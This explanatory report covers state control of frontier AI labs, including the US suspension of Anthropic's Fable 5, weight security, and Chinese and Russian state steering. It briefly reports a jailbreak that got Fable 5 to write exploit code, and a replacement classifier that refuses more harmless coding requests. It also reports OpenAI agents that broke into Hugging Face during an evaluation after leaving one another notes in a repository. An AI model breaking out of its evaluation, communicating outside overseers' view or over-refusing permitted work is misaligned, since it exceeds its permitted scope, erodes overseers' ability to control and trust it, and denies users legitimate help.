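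Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, raised the alarm. Its researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's report led to the government's action. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped escalate the matter and that the discussions reached the Treasury secretary. Anthropic was reportedly asked to fix the problem and disputed how serious it was. Neither claim has a named source.

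At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly informed the company of the decision (*US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access*).

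The Fable directive's legal basis was export control. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad, and the law also treats sharing that technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and the Fable directive appears to have worked the same way. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

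Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. It ran the same tasks on weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government has not published its own assessment.

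Officials may have worried less about those flaws than about the abilities behind the safeguards. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone had bypassed part of its protection within days. Anthropic admits that no known safeguard is perfect and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It warned that if a government recalled a model after every narrow jailbreak, it would stop nearly all new releases. This seems correct, since every lab has imperfect safeguards.

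The government lifted the restrictions in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The restriction had lasted eighteen days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

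According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lutnick's announcement came with conditions that Anthropic agreed to: looking for and addressing security risks, helping develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

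The episode shows how a government in an AI race could quickly keep a powerful model at home. The directive took effect at once, without a court order, a vote in Congress or any payment to Anthropic. Selected American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreigners could use even Fable 5. If officials believed a model would decide the race, they could leave such an arrangement in place much longer, although a company might then challenge it in court.

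### Protecting the weights

A lab may spend years and very large sums training a model, but the resulting weights fit on a few portable drives. A rival that steals them can remove the safeguards and study the model for weaknesses. Export controls on chips still matter after a theft because the rival needs chips to run the model.

In May 2024 RAND, a research organization with close ties to the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 types of attack and proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

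| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state service on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
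| 5 | The best state services on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

If a government thought a race was nearly over, its spies would presumably mount an attack of the last kind. Nevo and colleagues thought that no lab could yet defend itself against such an attack, and that labs would need help from national-security agencies. This need is the strongest practical reason for an intelligence service to work closely with a lab, because the service knows how such attacks are done.

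Labs have improved their defences since then. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protection to stop sophisticated criminals, but did not claim that it would defeat the best state services. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's security levels in its safety rules.

The threat has grown as well. RAND measured attackers by people, time and money, and a model that finds software flaws on its own reduces the need for all three. Glasswing's partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Defenders who get the model before attackers do can use it to repair their systems first.

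Labs also have to contain their own models, and RAND's scale was not designed for this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. The agents had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository in early May, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), which describes a presentation by OpenAI.

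There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading American model, although a successful theft might never come to light. The known cases are smaller:

- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its designs, the New York Times reported the following year, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.
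- In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared them with approved researchers.
- In January 2024 the French lab Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.
- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with companies in China.

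In three of the four cases, the person responsible probably had legitimate access to the files or got them from someone who did. Government review before release gives more people this kind of access. The June order therefore requires protection against insiders, and reviewers are reportedly supposed to hold models in high-security environments with detailed logs.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by using distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot easily verify these claims, which come from companies that want to keep Chinese competitors out.

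This kind of copying usually produces a weaker model than the original, but it can keep a follower close, as ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese labs' position suggests. Better protection for the weights does not prevent it, so labs have to detect suspicious customers. Governments can help by sharing what they know about the people behind the accounts.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

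The administration tried to bring these activities together in the autumn. On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord. According to NDTV Profit, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions about safety standards, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

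The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which introduced the official name "Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other material unless a statute sets the wording.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton oversees all the American intelligence agencies, but he had held that job for only two months and spent much of his career in finance, including as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

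- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic before its exclusion;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

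The White House has released few details of the Force's charter, so outsiders know about it from press reports. The Force must examine the dangers AI poses to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It must also study civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. Its most important task may be to consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. The government currently relies largely on promises such as the one Anthropic gave in June.

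The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The Force does not seem to have published anything in October or November. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's group. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states. It includes the FBI, which investigates economic espionage, so it may become more important than the Force in protecting model weights.

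Before Clayton's appointment, the intelligence agencies campaigned for a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Clayton has said that the risk of not being first is high. He expects oversight to develop through dialogue with companies, along the lines of risk management in banking. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubt that a task force can provide real protection without legislation behind it.

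### Consultation or review

The administration describes this as voluntary cooperation, and the formal documents support that. The June order creates no licensing requirement, CAISI works by agreement, and the companies signed the September accord without being legally required to. Labs also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers bring classified knowledge of how hostile states attack networks, and a lab would rather learn of a dangerous flaw before launch than after. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years before the Fable affair.

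Critics see an informal system of review before release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration did. His main evidence is the framework officials drew up under the June order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others on 4 August but have no plans to publish it.

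Nolan relays reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are reportedly supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a lab's own employees may have limited access to it during the review. Limiting their access would go well beyond ordinary consultation, because labs use unreleased models in their own research, so a 30-day review could delay a lab's next model as well as its current one.

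The Fable affair supports the critics more than the framework does. It showed every lab that the Commerce Department can remove a model from the market in an afternoon, and Anthropic got its models back on the market after promising, among other things, to give the government more access before release. OpenAI then worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model later that month. Neither company was legally required to do so, but a lab that refused would take a large commercial risk. Voluntary cooperation is now close to expected for the biggest closed models.

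The framework is still not a licensing system. A licensing authority publishes its criteria, must give a decision and can usually be challenged in court, and none of this applies here. No lab has publicly said that officials forbade a release under the framework. Without formal rules, the companies have less protection than they would under a licensing system, and Anthropic has asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to give the job to a civilian agency.

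Informal review also covers only companies that depend on the US government's goodwill. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the models that worry American officials most, released by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which answer to the Chinese government.

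## How China directs its private AI companies

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private companies, and the Chinese government has not taken over any of them. It influences their decisions through permits, investment, state customers and the Communist Party. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, calls this state steering. He argues that a government with so many ways to pressure a company has little reason to seize it. He compares the system to an exoskeleton that Beijing builds around its labs.

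Official doctrine allows private ownership. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirms that private firms are an important part of China's economy. Beijing also wants technology to be "self-reliant and controllable". Triolo takes this to mean that China should depend less on foreign suppliers and that officials should be able to govern the most important systems, which they can do without owning them.

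### Registration and party organizations

A company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, any generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out the tests. The developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

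Registration makes a company spend time and money on political filtering before a launch. It does not apply to models used only internally, so a lab could train a very capable system and use it for its own research without registering it. The Chinese tests also cover mostly content, whereas the American tests described earlier measure hacking ability. Registration would therefore be a poor way to detect a sudden jump in capability.

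The party also has organizations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three full party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private firm, the party organization's formal task is to carry out party policy and to guide and supervise the firm's compliance with the law. Officials can use it to pass on instructions and learn what managers are planning, but it gives them no formal vote on which model to build.

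Outsiders know little about how party organizations work in AI labs. US lawmakers argued in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025) that Chinese law now treats information about party influence, state ownership and military ties as secret. If they are right, the lack of public evidence that a company has party links is weak evidence that it has none.

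### Investment and computing power

China's best-known state technology fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third phase raised $47 billion in 2024 for chip-making equipment and materials. According to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026), companies it invests in have tended to gain state-aligned customers, protection from regulators and implied status as nationally important companies. In January 2025 the Big Fund helped set up a separate National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60.06 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

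In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The lawmakers' letter describes such "golden shares" as giving the state far more control than their size suggests, but nobody has published evidence of what the ByteDance director has blocked or changed.

Local governments subsidize computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that cover part of what companies pay to rent it. The Financial Times reported that November that some provinces with many data centres had cut electricity bills by up to half for centres that run Chinese chips. Such a discount encourages companies to train more and to choose Chinese chips, even if foreign ones are better.

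### State customers and national plans

The State Council (China's cabinet) set out the AI Plus programme in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. The programme's targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These adoption targets reward companies for cheap, reliable models that factories or hospitals can use now, but do nothing directly for companies that spend their money on a distant breakthrough.

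State-owned enterprises provide much of the demand for AI. China's three big state telecoms operators put DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services within weeks of its release in January 2025. SASAC is pressing the central state firms to invest in compute, and also wants them to support open-source work and coordinate the development of robots. A lab that sells to state firms gets steady income, but it has to meet their requirements on standards, security and, increasingly, chips.

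The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, goes further. As Triolo describes it, the plan provides for government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, evaluation of models and risk management throughout a system's life. It also calls for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. In a race, officials who could direct computing jobs to particular data centres could move one lab ahead of another without buying shares in either.

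### Limits on researchers' travel

After R1 made DeepSeek famous, insiders said employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. By May 2026, similar restrictions had spread to senior researchers at other private labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The justification was that their work could expose them to state or commercial secrets.

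Executives face lighter travel restrictions. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Dawn relayed in 2025, those who go abroad must report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they met. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the restrictions make it harder for foreign labs to recruit Chinese researchers or question them at conferences. They also give Chinese scientists working overseas a reason to stay there.

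### DeepSeek and the state

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company had no outside investors for its first three years. Liang's public contact with national leaders began in January 2025, when state television showed him at a government symposium with academics, officials and the heads of state conglomerates, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Premier Li Qiang invited comments on his annual work report at the symposium.

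Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, suggested that official connections could explain DeepSeek's rapid rise (Yam and Ha, 2025). The meeting with Li is documented, but R1 was already finished by then, so the meeting can't explain how DeepSeek built the model. Official attention grew afterwards. The Decoder reports that officials in Zhejiang province began screening potential investors before they could meet the company's managers.

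The clearest report of officials influencing a technical decision came in August 2025, when the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. The training runs failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. If the report is right, the state's preference delayed the lab by months.

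In 2026 DeepSeek began accepting outside money. It wanted to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The Big Fund was in talks to lead the first round but is not among the round's reported investors. The National AI Industry Investment Fund took a small stake.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
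|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | About 351 billion yuan, implied by an investor's filing | 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| State investors named | National AI Industry Investment Fund, about 980 million yuan | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life, the brokers CICC and CITIC Securities |
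| Largest outside investors | Tencent, 10 billion yuan; the battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion yuan each |

China's company register lists the 31 new partners (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). The state's share is less certain because the figure comes from reporting by The Information, summarized in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), and DeepSeek has not published its own account.

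These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of DeepSeek the state now owns. The second-round investors hold 17.265% of the company through a shared vehicle. If state investors' holdings match their share of the money, the sum is:

0.27 × 17.265% ≈ 4.7%

Nearly all of that stake carries no voting rights. DeepSeek separated voting rights from investment to protect the independence of its research, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure. The national fund seems to be the exception, since it did not have to invest through the non-voting vehicle. It may therefore have more influence than its small investment suggests, though nobody has reported that it has special rights.

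Liang's terms are strong evidence that DeepSeek is not a state company, at least in its formal ownership. They are weaker evidence of how he would respond to a request from Beijing, because he still needs permits, chips and approval to list on the Shanghai stock exchange.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese army

American concern about these companies centres on military-civil fusion, a policy meant to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA) use civilian technology and bring more competition into the arms industry. Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods in 1978, and Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, although officials now use the term less often in public.

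The most detailed evidence on who supplies the PLA comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, using keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked part of the results by hand. They then looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts.

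| Type of supplier | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies reporting no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations and won the most contracts, 764, but state firms won the valuable ones. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state firms or research bodies tied to the defence sector. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts of any private company, 20, for work such as speech processing and translation. Other private companies sold drones or satellite imaging.

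The figures cover only public notices, about a quarter of which give no price, and the classified contracts they omit are probably more sensitive. McFaul and colleagues also relied on companies' own accounts of their ownership, and some of the private companies almost certainly have informal ties to the state. Still, *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, also found that most of 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA were private technology companies founded after 2010.

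The PLA's tenders also tend to suit commercial vendors better than arms makers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds unusually explicit requests for sensitive tools, including deepfake generators and systems that recognize people by their walk. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which are easier to meet by adapting an existing product than by starting from scratch.

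None of this shows that China's frontier labs work for the PLA. McFaul and colleagues also studied contracts only through December 2024, the month before DeepSeek released R1, so their data can't show what happened after DeepSeek became famous.

### American claims about the labs and the intelligence law

American officials say the labs help China's military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist for assisting China's military modernization, and the Pentagon named Tencent and CATL, later DeepSeek's largest outside investors, as Chinese military companies. Tencent and CATL denied that they were. That June an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, and that it was named more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify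 this.

Triolo takes the opposite view, writing that "there is no evidence" that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. He contrasts them with Anthropic, which put its engineers inside the NSA.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that anyone who uses a model has had help from its maker. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military institute or a private contractor can download and install a model without asking the company. A tender that mentions DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the PLA wants the model, but not that DeepSeek's staff are working for the PLA. The State Department does claim that the company itself provided technical services, but it has published no contract or other document to support this. On the public record, Triolo is right about deep involvement, though the secrecy of Chinese procurement prevents a firmer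 conclusion.

Chinese law would let the state demand help from AI companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to fifteen days' detention or a criminal charge. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but it does not define intelligence work precisely or require a court to approve requests.

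DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company stores users' data in China, so such a request could cover it. It is not known whether the agencies have made one. The US government banned DeepSeek from federal agencies' computer systems in October 2026, and Beijing replied that it would protect its companies, according to headlines carried by The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*.

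A Chinese lab would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse its own military. Chinese writers on military AI recognize near-term dangers from autonomous weapons and later ones from superintelligence. According to Triolo's summary, they propose tighter state control and international rules, without a veto for private companies.

### American chip controls and China's response

The United States intervenes in China's AI industry mainly by denying it chips. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China their most powerful AI processors, and the controls also cover foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and now rates each chip with a simple product:

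processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to score about 2,400, but the US government restricted it too in April 2025, then reversed that decision in the summer.

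The Commerce Department loosened its controls more substantially in January 2026, when it agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000. That includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, such as the B200, which scores about 36,000. Buyers must show that the chips are not for military use, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many as it sells in the United States. By late 2026, the United States was allowing licensed sales of the second-best chips to China, while tighter rules on renting computing power made it harder for Chinese companies to use the best ones abroad.

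Beijing has responded with its own restrictions. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Chinese customs officers held up Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, and then the government gave selected companies, reportedly including DeepSeek, conditional permission to buy it. A Chinese lab that wants the H200 therefore needs approval from both Washington and Beijing, and Beijing can use its approval to favour particular labs.

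Huawei has gained most from this. It overtook Nvidia in China in 2026, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. According to the same report, China's total output of AI chips is a fraction of America's, and its technology is at least two generations behind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called a future in which DeepSeek's models appear first on Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for the United States. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but there is a real risk that other countries will adopt Chinese models and chips together.

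The wide gap in computing power and Zhipu's delayed releases suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese labs. The controls have probably also pushed some labs closer to the state. 杨 cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. It had funded itself for three years, but as chips became scarce, state telecoms companies and insurers supplied part of the money for this round and became shareholders.

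### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

China's official targets support Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that the country is racing to superintelligence. The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, and no published plan sets a date for AGI or combines the leading labs into one project. Chinese companies also release their models' weights, which would make little sense if those models were about to decide a contest for world power.

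The best opposing evidence comes from the companies. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the opposing evidence in a footnote, citing an NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

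Some evidence also comes from the state. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean existing general-purpose AI, so depending on the translation, the same document can read as declaring a race to AGI or as industrial policy. The passport rules limiting researchers' travel and the screening of investors are stronger evidence, because they are early forms of the secrecy and technology controls that Rendall and colleagues do not yet see.

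State investment in DeepSeek is weaker evidence of a state push for AGI than it looks. The investors knew that DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, but they may also have wanted a profit from the planned stock market listing or, in the telecoms companies' case, a supplier of models. Their shares carry no votes, so they can't use them to make DeepSeek work faster.

The evidence shows that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with growing state support, while the government's own goals are mostly about using AI in the economy. Much the same is true of the United States, where the Genesis Mission has no mandate to build AGI either. China's leaders could quickly change their priorities if they became convinced that an American lab was close to AGI.

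### When China might nationalize a lab

Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable, and the company resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or political unrest that regulators can't contain.
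- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- The United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power because labs rely on foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

He thinks the fourth may matter most. Even then, he would expect Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access for officials, control over who gets computing power, and partnerships with state firms or national laboratories. He would expect formal expropriation only if these measures failed or if one company became both essential and unmanageable.

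His main argument against seizure is that it would damage the lab the state wanted. A frontier lab depends on a small number of excellent researchers, quick decisions and the freedom to try ideas that may fail. If a ministry took over, some of the best people would leave and the rest would spend more time reporting to officials. Privileged access to state computing power might not make up for the loss. Chinese officials show some awareness of this in policy documents that emphasize pay, free movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms.

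The Soviet atomic programme is a counterexample to Triolo's argument. Beria got excellent work from scientists who had little choice about where they worked, though they had a known goal and a stolen design. Passport controls can keep talented people from leaving but can't make them do their best. The argument is therefore strongest while progress depends on new ideas. It would weaken if AI systems did most of the research, because a government that held the chips and the model weights would need fewer willing researchers.

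### How Chinese analysts see the American labs

Triolo reports that many Chinese observers, whom he does not name, already regard the leading American labs as part of a national security project. They can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the appointment of a former NSA director to OpenAI's board, President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act and the installation of frontier models on classified networks. When American executives compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons, an analyst who assumes that the companies and the government work together may take this as a statement of official intent.

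Triolo expects Beijing to see the restriction of Fable 5 the same way, as a sign that cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House work closely together, with safety a secondary matter. The episode may also have helped Chinese companies abroad. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable lost access overnight because of an American order, but nobody can switch off an open-weight Chinese model running on their own servers.

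## Russia's state AI programme

Russia has a national AI strategy, a presidential AI commission and two companies that build large language models, but no frontier lab. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would rule the world, according to Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*. He largely withdrew the remark on 26 November 2026, when he told a conference in Moscow that even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, and that AI will become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. His new position resembles the comparison of AI with electricity and suits a country that is behind.

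### Who builds the models

The main developer is Sberbank, the country's largest bank, in which the state owns just over half the shares. It launched its GigaChat model in 2023. Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, released YandexGPT the same year, after Western cloud services had withdrawn and ChatGPT had become inaccessible, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank.

Yandex is formally private. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024 for about 475 billion roubles. The Kremlin already had some protection against a foreign takeover, because in 2019 Yandex gave a foundation the power to block large share sales.

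Yandex and Sberbank have both drawn on foreign work, though Sberbank says it trained GigaChat Ultra from scratch. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba.

### What the state pays for

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. TASS reported that the revision made about 40 pages of changes and cited sanctions as a source of new difficulties. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, the revision also defined "strong artificial intelligence", a concept close to AGI. But the targets for 2030 concern use and capacity. AI is supposed to add more than 11 trillion roubles to GDP, and universities to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year.

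The government supports this through a federal project called Artificial Intelligence, which pays for research and training top specialists. The draft budget gives the project 8.66 billion roubles in 2027, down from 9.15 billion in 2026, according to CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026). Vedomosti's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reports that in November the government proposed adding 5 billion to the 2027 figure. The three-year total below comes from Prime's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" заложили более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026), the media and internet figures come from CNews' *Как власти потратят триллион на ИТ, медиа и связь* (2026), and total federal spending comes from Vedomosti's *Госдума приняла проект федерального бюджета во втором чтении* (2026).

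| Planned federal spending | Roubles | Dollars, at 82 roubles |
|---|---|---|
| AI project, 2027–29, before the proposed increase | 35.2 billion | $0.43 billion |
| Systems for controlling the internet, 2027–29 | 68 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Support for state media, 2027–29 | 240.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| All federal spending, 2027 | 48.7 trillion | $594 billion |

The AI project's share of federal spending in 2027 would be:

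8.66 billion ÷ 48.7 trillion ≈ 0.018%

Four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, more than the Russian government's entire budget for 2027. The table understates the Russian effort, though, because Sberbank pays for GigaChat out of its own profits, which were about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, and military research is in other parts of the budget. Putin seems wary of spending much more. He told Sberbank's own conference in November that the most advanced models require "huge new investments", that their commercial success is not assured and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

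### The presidential commission

Putin has created committees faster than he has provided money. In November 2025 he called for a headquarters to direct the industry and said that dependence on foreign models was a matter of sovereignty, according to Kommersant's *Путин создал комиссию по вопросам развития ИИ*. In January 2026 he ordered the government to approve a national plan for adopting AI by 1 June. The state nuclear company Rosatom and the power grid operator Rosseti had to produce a plan for data centres by the same date, according to CNews' *Путин поручил создать национальный план развития и внедрения ИИ в России* (2026).

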